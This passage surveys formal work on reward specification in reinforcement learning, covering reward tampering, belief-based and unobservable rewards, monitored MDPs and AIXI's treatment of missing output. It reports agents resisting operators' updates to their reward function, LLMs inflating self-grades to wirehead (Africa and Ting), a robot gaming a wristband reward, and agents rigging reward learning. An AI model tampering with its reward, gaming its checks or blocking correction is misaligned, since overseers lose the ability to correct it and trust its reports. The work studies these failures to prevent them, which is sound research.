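The problem with changing functions takes a new form when reward depends on beliefs, because a belief is a list of numbers whose meaning depends on the model that produced it. One model might write 90 per cent confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and its successor might write it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that takes these numbers as input would then encourage the opposite behaviour, though nothing in the world had changed. The reversed variable $\tilde r$ has the same effect on Hibbard's agent. A TI-considering agent may therefore try to prevent further training of its model, but a TI-ignoring agent has no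 reason to do so, provided its model affects the world only through its actions.

Everitt and colleagues also prove that a reward function with access to the whole record of actions and observations can solve the input problem, as long as some fixed policy reliably does the task. One such function rewards the agent only for following that policy. In one of their grids, it would reward the agent for going up, then right, then stopping. As they point out, a designer who knew that much could program the moves directly.

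### What each method must be given

Current-function optimisation needs a specified reward function that the agent can run on imagined futures. A chess program has such a function, but BoMAI does not, because its reward comes from a person, and no one can obtain that person's judgement of a state that has not happened. A designer could train a substitute on the rewards recorded so far, but like any learned reward predictor, it might follow the cell instead of the key. The agent would then optimise whichever function training had produced, and protecting that function from tampering would not correct it if it was wrong.

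*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains why an agent might come to favour the memory cell that holds its reward. Even a reward function trained on human feedback runs as a program that computes a number from observations. A computer stores that number in memory, then passes it to the training procedure. An agent that never had a chance to tamper with this mechanism during training might later work out that all its past rewards had come from it, and act very differently once it could tamper.

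Belief-based rewards need a correct representation of the state and a reward function that computes reward from it correctly. The agent's observations must also show, at least sometimes, whether the task is going well. If a stored 1 looks the same whether the operator pressed 1 or a fault wrote it, and no other observation distinguishes the two cases, the agent's beliefs cannot distinguish them either. Hibbard's method also requires the model to have recognisable parts, which Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter did not assume they would find.

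A third approach needs either uncorrupted evidence or an accurate account of how the evidence is corrupted. Everitt and colleagues describe agents that hold a prior over the intended reward function and treat the user's feedback as data about it. In the grid, such an agent goes straight to the user if it knows that the user's information is trustworthy. It has no reason to falsify the feedback, since false data would only mislead it. But the designers must specify how likely each piece of feedback would be under each candidate reward function, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so cannot learn this from experience. If they assume that feedback always comes from a roughly rational user, the agent will misread feedback that someone has tampered with and may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

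A designer can avoid specifying those likelihoods by having the agent optimise the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy. The agent then has to predict how the user would have behaved in that case, which requires an accurate causal model of the user. In both versions the agent may still seek more information than people wish to give, and Everitt and colleagues mention forceful interrogation as a possible result.

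### Tests on trained systems

Africa and Ting (2025) similarly separate an implemented reward on observations from an intended reward on the hidden state in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* They prove that if some tampering action always produces an observed reward of 1, and honest actions earn at most $r_{\text{task}}<1$ on average, then the best policy always takes the tampering action, with an advantage of at least $1-r_{\text{task}}$. The proof is short because it assumes a lot, including that the tampering action is available in every state, which rules out an operator noticing the tampering and switching the agent off.

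The experiment meets this requirement by design. Two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, did a task and then graded their own work from 0 to 1. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but the reward came from an external score.

When Llama's reward was its own grade for one-sentence summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the external score stayed near 0.05. With external reward and no self-grading, both were about 0.20. On summaries, self-grades exceeded the external score by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by 0.55 when they did not. The external score measures overlap with a reference summary, and a decent summary can score low on it, so some of the 0.55 may not be overconfidence. But this affects both conditions, and the difference between 0.92 and 0.55 comes from control of the reward. The difference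 is not evidence that the models planned to seize their reward, because training strengthens whatever earned a high reward, and giving a high grade was enough to earn one.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, apply the current-function idea to ordinary deep reinforcement learning. Their agent treats each new experience as a proposed change to itself. If the reward differs enough from what its learned reward model predicted, the agent trains two temporary copies, one with the new experience and one without. It then estimates how well each copy would do, using its current reward model for the near future and its current value estimates beyond that. It keeps the experience only if learning from it does not lower this score.

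If these estimates are always within $\varepsilon$ of the true value, the agent rejects any experience that would lower its true performance by more than $2\varepsilon$, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than $2\varepsilon$. This bound compares two copies at a single decision. The agent keeps updating its standards from the experiences it accepts, so its safety in the long run depends on those standards remaining accurate.

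One test used a version of rocks and diamonds in which diamonds earn 1 per step and rocks lose 1, but a switch makes rocks appear to earn 10. The ordinary learner exploited this flaw, while the modified agent performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. The same pattern held in three other grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks.

But the agent needed its standards in advance. For the grid worlds, Opryshko and colleagues first trained it in a copy of the environment with no way to cheat. The robots could start from random movements, which rarely set off the false reward. Another grid contains a small delusion box, a bucket that makes every tile look like a watered tomato. There the researchers gave the agent a model of the environment without the delusion to use when scoring its two copies. The test therefore shows what the agent does with a correct representation,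 but not whether it could have learned one. In most of the experiments, the scoring also used the environment's true dynamics.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes more broadly from this line of work that an agent treats the process that sets its goals, including the people involved, as one more part of the environment to shape. This is true of the standard agent and of the TI-considering agent that blocks its operators' update, but not of the TI-ignoring agent, which under the stated assumptions has no incentive to influence its reward function. For the same reason, the TI-ignoring agent won't protect a correct reward function from an accident or from someone else's interference. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two designs depends on which danger worries the designers more.

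## Rewards the learner never observes

An agent can also have a goal whose results it never observes. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates money to protect people in Africa from malaria. She will probably never see the result. Designers might want an artificial agent to have such goals too, for instance if it can only find out how well it is doing by asking a person, who can't answer questions all day.

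Kosoy starts from a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the world has a hidden state. When the agent acts, a transition function produces the next state and an observation, and a reward function gives each state a value:

$$T:\mathcal S\times\mathcal A\rightsquigarrow\mathcal S\times\mathcal O,\qquad R:\mathcal S\to[0,1].$$

Here $\mathcal S$ contains the states of a model, not of the real world. In the usual version the agent receives the reward at every step, but in Kosoy's it might not, so a history $h$ contains only actions and observations. The agent starts with a prior over pairs $(T,R)$.

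### A bit that no observation reveals

Suppose the world contains a bit that never changes and is 1 with probability 0.7. At every step the agent guesses the bit, and it gets a reward of 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise. It never sees the reward, and its observation is always blank. Always guessing 1 gives an expected reward of 0.7 per step. No policy does better, because no history contains any evidence about the bit.

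A natural simplification is to replace the unobserved reward with its expected value given the history,

$$\bar R(h)=\mathbb E\big[R(s)\mid h\big].$$

The agent can calculate $\bar R$, which is 0.7 after it names 1 and 0.3 after it names 0. The average of $\bar R$ over histories equals the average of $R$, so each policy's expected total reward is the same under both. The agent can therefore use $\bar R$ in place of $R$ to choose a policy.

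It does change the agent's regret against a reference agent that knows the true environment from the start, averaged over the prior.

| | True reward per step | Expected reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that always names 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Reference agent that knows the bit | 1 | 0.7 |
| Regret | 0.3 | 0 |

The reference agent always names the right bit and receives a reward of 1 at each step. If $\bar R$ replaces $R$, knowing the bit gives it no advantage, because $\bar R$ assigns 0.7 to naming 1 whatever the bit is. Over 1,000 steps, the true regret is 300, and the regret computed with $\bar R$ is zero.

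Regret is supposed to measure whether an agent learns, but the substituted regret can't. Suppose the agent also has a third action, which earns no reward but reveals the bit. Over $m$ steps, an agent that looks first and then names the right bit earns $m-1$, which beats $0.7m$ once $m$ is at least 4. Over 100 steps it earns 99, so its true regret is 1, or 0.01 per step. Under $\bar R$, the reference agent has to look too, even though it already knows the bit, because $\bar R$ gives the full reward of 1 only after the history has revealed the bit. It therefore also earns 99, and the regret is again zero. The substituted regret is zero whether or not the agent can learn the bit, while the true regret differs between the two cases.

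Kosoy also objects that an ordinary learning algorithm that takes $\bar R$ as input may need far more computation than one that exploits how $\bar R$ arises, because $\bar R$ depends on the whole history and is more complicated than $R$.

### States defined by what the agent could observe

Kosoy's own example is much like the hidden bit, but with even odds. It shows that a problem can be unlearnable even if the agent knows $R$ exactly and can always undo its mistakes. This happens because two states with no observable difference between them have different rewards. She compares this to Alice caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster in a world that behaves the same whether or not it exists. Caring about people in Africa is different, because someone could check on them.

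To fix this, she defines a state by the interactions it allows. An instrumental state specifies, for each action, the probability of each observation and the instrumental state that follows it. Unrolled over all future steps, this is a complete stochastic environment, much like one of BoMAI's world-models without the reward. Two instrumental states are identical if every policy produces the same distribution over histories from both.

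This removes the problem with Hibbard's reversed variable. The original and reversed models label their states differently, but corresponding states lead to the same future observations, so they are the same instrumental state and have the same reward.

An instrumental reward function is a continuous, affine function of the instrumental state. "Affine" means that the reward for a mixture of two states is the same mixture of their rewards. Kosoy requires the function to be affine because an agent can't tell a mixture of two instrumental states from a lottery between them.

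The requirement rules out some rewards that sound reasonable. Suppose a device has two buttons and one lamp, and it breaks after a single press. Its state is then a pair of numbers, the probability that the lamp lights after each button. A device in state (1, 1) lights whichever button the agent presses, and one in state (0, 0) never lights. In states (1, 0) and (0, 1), only one of the buttons works. An even lottery between the first two devices gives a probability of one half for each button, and so does an even lottery between the last two. The two lotteries are therefore the same instrumental state, which means that

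$$R(1,1)+R(0,0)=R(1,0)+R(0,1).$$

A reward function that gives 1 to devices whose buttons agree and 0 to the rest is not instrumental, because that would require $1+1=0+0$. If the device worked for two presses, the agent could try both buttons, and the reward function would be instrumental.

Instrumental states also concern only the future. If the operator's key press leaves no trace the agent could ever find, an instrumental reward function can't depend on it, but a real-world feature can.

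### Rewards that an experiment can estimate

Kosoy proves that instrumental rewards are exactly those that some experiment can estimate. An experiment is a policy $\pi$ that is certain to stop eventually, together with a bounded score $r$ for the history it produces. For every instrumental reward function there is an experiment with

$$R(\mu)=\mathbb E_{h\sim\mu^\pi}\big[r(h)\big],$$

where $\mu$ is the instrumental state in which the experiment begins and $\mu^\pi$ is the distribution of histories that $\pi$ then produces. Conversely, every experiment defines an instrumental reward function. A single run may give a misleading score, even one outside the range of $R$, but the average over runs is correct.

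The experiment may destroy what it measures. Kosoy imagines an agent that wants paperclips to exist inside a closed box. It controls manipulators in the box with levers and can open a shutter to look in, but opening the shutter makes the manipulators move chaotically and ruin whatever they have made. The agent has to look a few times to learn how the levers work, then keep the shutter closed so that the paperclips can exist.

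The theorem also implies that whether tampering is rewarded depends on the experiment. If the experiment is to read the memory cell, a state in which the peculiar string has overwritten the cell with a 1 has a reward of 1, as in the cell model. If the experiment is to watch a recording of the key, the same state has a reward of 0, unless the agent can also replace the recording. Designers choose what the reward stands for by choosing the experiment, but this works only if the agent can't reach a state in which the experiment gives a false result.

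The reward could also depend on the history, so that it is 0 in any state the agent reached by sending the string. Kosoy calls such functions semi-instrumental. For any policy and any prior, one of these functions makes that policy optimal. Pursuing one is therefore little evidence that an agent is intelligent or has a goal, and she thinks the narrower class is a better model of goal-directed behaviour.

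### How quickly such an agent can learn

Kosoy's regret bound covers a simpler case, in which the agent sees the state but doesn't know what it signifies. For example, a robot must sort gold and silver balls by weight. It sees which balls are gold, but it doesn't know whether gold is heavier than silver until it runs an experiment. The bound states that for some constant $C$ there are policies whose regret satisfies

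$$\limsup_{\gamma\to1}\;\frac{\mathrm{Reg}(\gamma)}{\sqrt[3]{(\tau+t_{\text{est}})(D_{\text{MB}}+1)(D_{\text{RVO}}+1)(1-\gamma)\ln\frac{1}{1-\gamma}}}\;\le\;C.$$

The agent discounts future rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps it cares about. $\mathrm{Reg}(\gamma)$ is regret on a per-step scale, and the bound makes it shrink to zero as the agent becomes more patient. This holds under several conditions:

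- The sets of states and actions are finite.
- In every state, the agent has an experiment that estimates the reward, and the expected length of these experiments is at most $t_{\text{est}}$.
- There are no traps. The advantage of starting in the best state instead of the worst, which $\tau$ measures, stays bounded however patient the agent is.
- The set of reward functions that the agent considers possible is not too rich. $D_{\text{MB}}$ and $D_{\text{RVO}}$ are two measures of its size.

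The hidden bit violates the second condition because no experiment reveals it. Ignoring the logarithm, an agent needs a horizon about eight times as long to halve the bound. When the agent observes its reward, the corresponding bound has a square root instead of the cube root, so a horizon four times as long is enough.

The condition on traps excludes most real dangers, including the agent's own destruction. Kosoy considers a robot bodyguard that can save someone only by blocking bullets with its own body. If the robot observes nothing after it is destroyed, every way of being destroyed leads to the same instrumental state. That state has a constant reward, which can't depend on whether the person survived. Arbitrary rewards on hidden states could depend on this, but then the problem may no longer be learnable. Kosoy suggests that the robot could rely on an external adviser who knows about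 the traps, but she leaves the proof for later work.

### Rewards and events on complete histories

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, avoid hidden rewards by defining reward on what the agent has seen. They start from a partially observable process with no reward function, which they call a world model, and they assume the agent knows it. The process ends after $n$ steps. If $\mathcal H_n$ is the set of complete histories of actions and observations, a reward function and the indicator of an event $X$ are maps

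$$R:\mathcal H_n\to\mathbb R,\qquad I_X:\mathcal H_n\to[0,1].$$

If the history settles whether $X$ happened, $I_X$ is 1 or 0. Otherwise, $I_X$ is the probability of $X$ given the complete history. The event "the hidden bit is 1" has an indicator of 0.7 on every history. Armstrong and O'Rourke use an unseen fair coin to make the same point. One could add the coin to the world model, but setting its indicator to one half on every history is simpler and gives the same results for all calculations within the model.

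Three kinds of function have now served as formal accounts of reward, and they take different inputs.

| Function | Input | Who has the input |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world feature | The state of the real world at one moment | Nobody, in general |
| Instrumental reward function | The probabilities of all future observations, for every way of acting | The agent can estimate the output by experiment |
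| Reward or indicator on histories | The complete record of actions and observations | The agent, once the process ends |

A feature's value of 0.7 might be the fraction of the sky that cloud covers, which is a fact about the world, whereas an indicator's value of 0.7 is a degree of uncertainty about an event that either happened or didn't. An indicator of a hidden event is already an expected value, so Kosoy's point about regret applies to any reward that includes such an indicator.

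As features, the key and the cell are different functions of the world's state, regardless of what anyone knows, but their indicators differ only if the history and the world model imply different probabilities for them. After the peculiar string, the world model implies that the operator pressed 0 and the cell holds 1, so the indicators differ even if the agent has seen neither. This result depends on Armstrong and O'Rourke's assumption that the agent already knows the true world model, which BoMAI has to learn.

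Several events can share one indicator, such as heads on each of two unseen fair coins. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept this and treat the indicator as the basic object, since nothing in the model distinguishes the events.

An agent may be able to influence an event that its reward depends on. In the paper, an event is unriggable if, after any partial history, its expected indicator is the same for every policy. The hidden bit is unriggable, but a wristband in the paper's main example is not.

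In that example, a robot is meant to give wristbands to concert visitors who look old enough to drink, and later serves drinks. Half the visitors are adults, and judging by appearance is right two times out of three. The robot gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. It also loses 1 if it asks to see identification, or if a human inspector, who checks 1 per cent of visitors, has to correct its decision. Its expected reward is about 0.50 per visitor if it gives wristbands only to those who look adult. The robot gives them to everybody instead, because that raises its expected reward to 0.99.

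One of their remedies replaces "the visitor has a wristband" with "the visitor would have one if the robot always checked identification". The reward then depends only on the visitor's age, which the robot can't change and usually can't see. For a visitor who looks adult, gets a wristband and isn't corrected by the inspector, the indicator's expected value is 200/299, or about 0.67. With this reward, the robot gives wristbands and drinks to exactly the visitors it believes are adults, and it no longer gains by changing who wears a wristband.

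### Learning which reward function applies

The agent may also have to learn what its reward function is. *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning*, a forum post, models this as a process with no reward function, together with a finite list of candidate reward functions. Any method of learning the reward, such as asking questions or watching people, is then a function from complete histories to probabilities over the candidates. This definition includes very bad methods as well as good ones.

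*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) shows that an agent may even accept a loss under every candidate in order to influence what it learns. Suppose the candidates are $R_A$ and $R_B$, and the agent has two plans:

| Plan | Total under $R_A$ | Total under $R_B$ | Function the agent ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask honestly | 6 | 3 | $R_B$ |
| Prompt a different answer | 5 | 2 | $R_A$ |

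Asking honestly is better under both candidate reward functions. But an agent that scores each plan with the function it will have after following that plan gives 3 to asking honestly and 5 to prompting the different answer, so it prompts.

This learning process is riggable, because the agent's choice changes what it should expect to learn. An unriggable process can still lead the agent to the wrong task. Suppose the designers are equally likely to want task A or task B, but always want the harder one, which earns a reward of 2, while the easier one earns 10. Before asking which they want, the agent can cross two wires so that it hears the opposite of their answer and believes it. The process is unriggable because the agent has an even chance of hearing "A" whether or not it crosses the wires. But if it crosses them, it always ends up with the easier task, which the designers don't want.

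To prevent this, the learning process must be uninfluenceable, meaning the agent learns about a fact its actions can't change, such as what the designers wanted before the agent started. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* concedes in its conclusion that designers then have to settle a great deal in advance. If the agent learns by "asking a parent", someone has to define "asking" and "parent", which is as hard as formally specifying which event in the world is an operator pressing a key.

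Another line of work postpones the reward. In *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026), a learner explores for a number of episodes without seeing rewards, then receives the true reward function and must produce a nearly optimal policy without further exploration. In the reward-agnostic version, it knows beforehand the class the reward function will come from. This approach separates learning how the world works from learning what is valuable, but requires a reward function written in terms of states the learner can recognise.

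### Rewards that a monitor sometimes shows

In practice, a reward is often visible only part of the time. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) study agents that interact with both an environment and a monitor. At each step the monitor shows either the true reward or nothing, and hidden rewards still count towards the agent's return. The agent can sometimes influence the monitor, for example by pressing a button to switch it on. The monitor never shows a false reward, so the framework covers a camera that is off but not one with a picture taped over the lens.

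An agent that can eventually observe every reward can learn an optimal policy. If it can never observe some of them, many reward functions fit everything it could see, and there may be no policy that is best for all of them. In that case, Kazemipour and colleagues ask for the policy that would be best if every unobservable reward had its lowest possible value. In their illustration, one path leads to gold bars, another leads to a snake, and a third leads to either a snake or a treasure chest, but the agent can never see which. The agent takes the gold, even if the third path leads to the chest.

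This rule gives the agent no reason to prefer either value for the hidden bit, because the worst-case reward is 0 whether it names 0 or 1. A Bayesian agent prefers 1 because of its prior, and its expected reward of 0.7 is only as reliable as that prior.

Pessimism could also stop an agent from seeking out rewards it could observe with some effort. The algorithm of Kazemipour and colleagues therefore devotes some episodes to finding unseen rewards and otherwise assumes the worst about rewards it has never seen. They prove a bound, which holds with high probability, on the number of steps where the algorithm falls more than $\varepsilon$ short of the best worst-case policy. The bound grows in proportion to $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the smallest non-zero probability of observing a reward, so a monitor that works a twentieth as often can make it twenty times as large. They also show that this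 dependence on $\rho$ is essentially unavoidable.

In tests on 48 small benchmark problems, the algorithm did better than the previous best method on 43 and about equally well on the other five. In another test, the monitor, when on, showed rewards only 5 per cent of the time. The algorithm still learned to avoid the states whose rewards were never visible, and it needed about 30 per cent fewer steps if the researchers told it how the monitor worked.

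### Guessing the rewards in unmonitored places

An agent could instead guess unseen rewards from similar cases. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, trained a neural network to predict rewards for a simulated robot that waters plants. In one experiment, the robot could see its reward only on steps where it accepted a penalty of 0.2. With the learned predictor, it soon stopped accepting the penalty and kept watering correctly. When the researchers instead counted each unseen reward as 0, the robot went on accepting the penalty at every step.

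In another experiment, the monitor covered only the left half of the room. The robot could not learn from its observations whether watering was also good on the right, so no policy was optimal for every reward function that fit the evidence. The robot still watered plants about equally well in both halves. This worked because the same rewards applied on both sides and the network happened to generalise that way.

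The same tendency caused a failure when Mohammedalamen and Bowling put cacti in the unmonitored half, where watering one carried a penalty of 1. Cacti and ordinary plants looked different in the robot's input, but the robot watered both at similar rates. It never observed the penalty, so further training gave it no incentive to stop.

To make the policy more cautious, they then trained 500 reward predictors from different random starting points. They repeatedly drew ten and improved the policy against either the one or the five that predicted the lowest reward. The robot met several unfamiliar plants in the unmonitored half. The ordinary predictor had led it to water one kind about four times per episode, more often than it watered ordinary plants in the monitored half. The cautious policies cut this to about a fifth and watered ordinary plants slightly more.

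The test was easier than the one the robot had failed, because the monitored half now contained cacti too. The method also depends on the predictors disagreeing about unfamiliar things. If all 500 had made the same mistake about a plant, even the lowest prediction would have been too high.

### Learning from something other than the reward

Sometimes the agent never sees a separate reward but does see something related to it. In the simplest case, it repeatedly chooses among $k$ actions and receives a signal instead of the loss each choice incurs. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) obtains total regret of order $\sqrt{T\log k}$ over $T$ rounds for locally observable problems. Roughly, a problem is locally observable if trying two rival actions provides enough information to estimate the difference between their losses, even if the learner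 knows neither loss by itself.

Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan (2026), in *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback*, consider a learner that sees only its total reward at the end of each episode, and none of the states it passed through. Regret grows only as $\sqrt T$ with the number of episodes, but exponentially with episode length, and they show that this exponential growth is unavoidable. Their algorithm performed about as well as one that received full details in tests on a problem of choosing items as they appear one by one.

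Feedback can also be a reaction that the learner has to interpret. In Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback*, each episode ends with a hidden reward of 0 or 1 and a visible reaction from the user. Users may express satisfaction in different ways. For a given user and final state, the reaction depends only on the reward, and some unknown rule recovers the reward from the reaction.

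Suppose a chatbot has ten possible replies and tries them at random. One reaction follows only the third reply, and another follows the remaining nine. The third reply is either the only one that pleased the user or the only one that didn't. The data fit both readings equally well, much as observed rewards fit both a world and its mirror world when rewards may be corrupt. Zhang and colleagues choose between the readings by assuming that, where the choice of action matters, fewer than half the actions succeed on average and at least one is clearly better, so the rarer reaction signals success.

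With this assumption, their algorithm's total regret grows as $T^{3/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the average regret per episode takes about sixteen times as many episodes. It would take about four times as many if total regret grew as $\sqrt T$. They report that the algorithm learned users' individual preferences in a simulated process and on a dataset of real bookings.

In some states, every action has the same expected reward, $c$, and reactions give no information about $c$. The learner needs to know $c$ to decide whether such a state is worth reaching, so Zhang and colleagues assume that the designer supplies it. For a chatbot stuck giving a generic "I don't know", they suggest setting $c$ to 0.

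## Universal agents and models that may give no output

In the cases so far, the world produced a reward that the agent could not always see. A model can also fail to predict any reward. Some of the programs in AIXI's model class eventually loop forever without printing another observation or reward. Nobody can remove them all in advance, because no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will keep producing output.

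*On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* uses a prior in which the probability of a string is the chance that a universal machine, running a program chosen by fair coin flips, begins its output with that string. Some of these programs stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can sum to less than 1.

### The missing probability

Take a program for a single choice between two actions. If the action is "safe", the program prints a reward of 0.3. If the action is "risky", it reads a random bit, then prints a reward of 0.5 if the bit is 1 and loops forever if the bit is 0. The observation is always blank.

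After "safe", the probabilities of the possible outputs sum to 1, as they should for a stochastic function. After "risky", the only possible output has a probability of 0.5. In general, to find the missing probability of a model $\nu$ after history $h$ and action $a$, we add up the probabilities of all its possible outputs and subtract the total from 1:

$$L_\nu(h,a)=1-\sum_{o,r}\nu(o,r\mid h,a).$$

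Here $L_\nu$ is 0 after "safe" and 0.5 after "risky". A model whose probabilities may sum to less than 1 defines a semimeasure.

If the agent chose "risky" at every step of a longer game, the output would stop before the first reward with probability 1/2, after exactly one reward with probability 1/4, after two with probability 1/8, and so on. These probabilities sum to 1, so counting histories that stop as possible outcomes accounts for all the probability. Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter prove in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that every semimeasure that gives the empty history probability 1 corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability measure on the set of finite and infinite histories.

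The definition of modelling a feature does not cover histories that stop. A properly timed feature has a value after every action, so the probabilities of its values always sum to 1. If a program has some probability of giving no output, its output probabilities sum to less than 1, so it models no properly timed feature until someone specifies what missing output counts as. That choice can determine which feature the program models.

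Suppose a program simulates an operator who presses 1 seven times out of ten, but the program loops forever whenever he would press 0. If we scale up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1, the program predicts a 1 every time, so it models a feature that is always 1 instead of the key he presses. If we instead count missing output as a reward of 0 from then on, the program's probability of a 1 is 0.7 at the first step, 0.49 at the second and 0.343 at the third. It then models whether the operator has pressed only 1 so far, which also differs from the key he presses at each step.

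Cohen and colleagues chose the second convention for BoMAI. If one of its machines never moves on to the next action, the corresponding world-model outputs a reward of 0 and an empty observation at every later step. The operator cannot enter an empty observation, so his next entry refutes any model on which the machine was certain to have stalled. This rule makes every machine define a full stochastic function, but no program could apply it in all cases, because a machine with an unbounded tape may just be taking a long time.

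### What missing output is worth

The scaling method is known as Solomonoff normalisation, after Ray Solomonoff, who introduced the universal prior:

$$\nu_{\text{norm}}(o,r\mid h,a)=\frac{\nu(o,r\mid h,a)}{1-L_\nu(h,a)}.$$

Normalisation is undefined if the output is certain to stop, because it then divides zero by zero. The result also depends on whether we normalise each model or the mixture. Suppose two models have equal weight, and one always outputs a reward of 1 while the other outputs a reward of 0 half the time and otherwise nothing. If we normalise each model first, the mixture gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1/2. If we mix first, the rewards 1 and 0 have probabilities 1/2 and 1/4, which normalise to 2/3 and 1/3. Mixing first therefore gives less influence to models that often output nothing.

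In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. An agent is a function from histories to actions, so if no further observation arrives, it never acts again. They also model death explicitly, as a state that the agent can never leave and in which it receives a reward of 0 at every step. They prove that every policy has the same value under both descriptions. Missing output is therefore worth 0 to such an agent, even though no one has written that value into its model.

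Because of the zero, adding a constant to every reward can change which action the agent chooses. In the one-step example, the safe action is worth 0.3 and the risky one is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the agent chooses the safe action. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, the safe action is worth −0.7 and the risky one is worth 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25, so the agent chooses the risky action.

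| Treatment of missing output | Safe | Risky | Safe after subtracting 1 | Risky after subtracting 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalise | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Always worth 0 | 0.3 | 0.25 | −0.7 | −0.25 |
| Explicit death state, whose reward shifts with the rest | 0.3 | 0.25 | −0.7 | −0.75 |

With ordinary probabilities and a fixed number of steps, subtracting the same amount from every reward never changes which action is best. Here the choice changes only in the middle row, where every outcome except the missing one has lost 1. Subtracting just over 0.1 would have been enough to change it.

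Martin and colleagues prove the general version for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are non-negative and some action has positive value, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. They tentatively suggest giving an agent negative rewards as a safety device, so that it destroys itself once it becomes able to. They add that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous, and that it would be hard to give it a safe way to destroy itself.

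There are two ways to treat the end of a model's output as worth 0. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 on the first of two steps, and then the output stops. The recursive value function counts the reward already received and gives a total of 1. The iterative value function counts only histories that reach the last step, so it gives 0. *On the Computability of AIXI* points out that only the recursive version maximises expected reward.

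### Why survival makes an agent bolder

A learning agent can never see evidence that the environment's output is likely to stop. Each time the agent takes an action with missing probability $L$ and still receives an output, the odds of a risky environment against its normalised version, in which the output never stops, are multiplied by $1-L$. If the agent chooses "risky" ten times and receives a reward each time, the odds fall by a factor of 1,024. It then expects nearly 0.5 from the risky action and prefers it to the safe one, although the true chance of an output is still one half.

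The only possible evidence for the risky environment is the end of the agent's experience, which the agent can't learn from. Martin and colleagues prove that if the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step almost surely goes to zero along any history that continues forever.

That covers only the actions AIXI takes. In their example, one action is always safe and another is like jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so the risky environment and its normalised version make identical predictions for every action it takes, and their odds never change. AIXI can therefore go on believing that jumping would be fatal. The same limitation prevents ordinary answers from distinguishing the key from the memory cell, but here it preserves a useful belief.

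It isn't clear that missing probability has much to do with death. A program could simulate someone smashing the agent's computer and then print blank observations forever, with no missing probability. Another could stall halfway through an ordinary conversation because of a badly written calculation. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death.

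*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes semimeasures as mainly a technical trick and states that their interpretation makes no difference. This is reasonable for the paper's theorems, which assume rewards between 0 and 1. If rewards can be negative, however, the agent's choices depend on how its designers count missing output.

### Utilities on histories

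*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* generalises AIXI's sum of rewards to a utility function $u$ that assigns a number to each complete history, so the environment can output observations alone. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under its universal mixture.

Wyeth and Hutter require $u$ to be continuous, which means that a long enough beginning of a history nearly determines its utility. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step $t$ is worth $1-1/t$. The agent should press at some point, but it would always do better to wait one more step.

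Histories that stop also need utilities, and under the death interpretation designers assign one to each. Wyeth and Hutter propose an alternative from the theory of imprecise probability, which represents incomplete knowledge by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. On this view, a model that stops producing output leaves the probabilities of what comes next unspecified. The set therefore contains every distribution that keeps the probabilities the model does give and divides the missing probability among possible continuations in any way.

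The agent then judges each policy by its lowest expected utility over the set. For a non-negative utility, this minimum equals the Choquet integral,

$$\oint u\,d\nu=\int_0^\infty \nu(u\ge b)\,db,$$

where $\nu(u\ge b)$ is the probability the model definitely gives to a utility of at least $b$. In the one-step example, suppose rewards can be anything from 0 to 1. The risky action gives a probability of 0.5 to every threshold $b$ up to 0.5 and none to higher ones, so its value is 0.25, as before. After we subtract 1 from every reward, the worst possible reward is −1. The risky action is then worth 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.75, and the agent still chooses the safe action.

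If rewards are non-negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral then equals AIXI's usual recursive value. The condition matters in another of their examples, where the agent chooses action 1 or 2 at every step and receives that number as its reward. Each choice of 2 also has a one in two chance of stopping the output. They weight the reward at step $t$ by $2^{-t}$. If missing output is worth 0, always choosing 1 has a value of 1 and always choosing 2 has a value of 2/3.

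The worst-case rule reverses this. The lowest reward is now 1, so the rule assigns a reward of 1 to every step after the output stops. The expected reward at step $t$ from always choosing 2 is therefore $1+2^{-t}$, and the discounted total is 4/3. A rule that is pessimistic about rewards can leave an agent with no aversion to the output stopping. Wyeth and Hutter also concede that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism. An agent that assumed the best possible continuation would value the risky action in the one-step example at 0.75.

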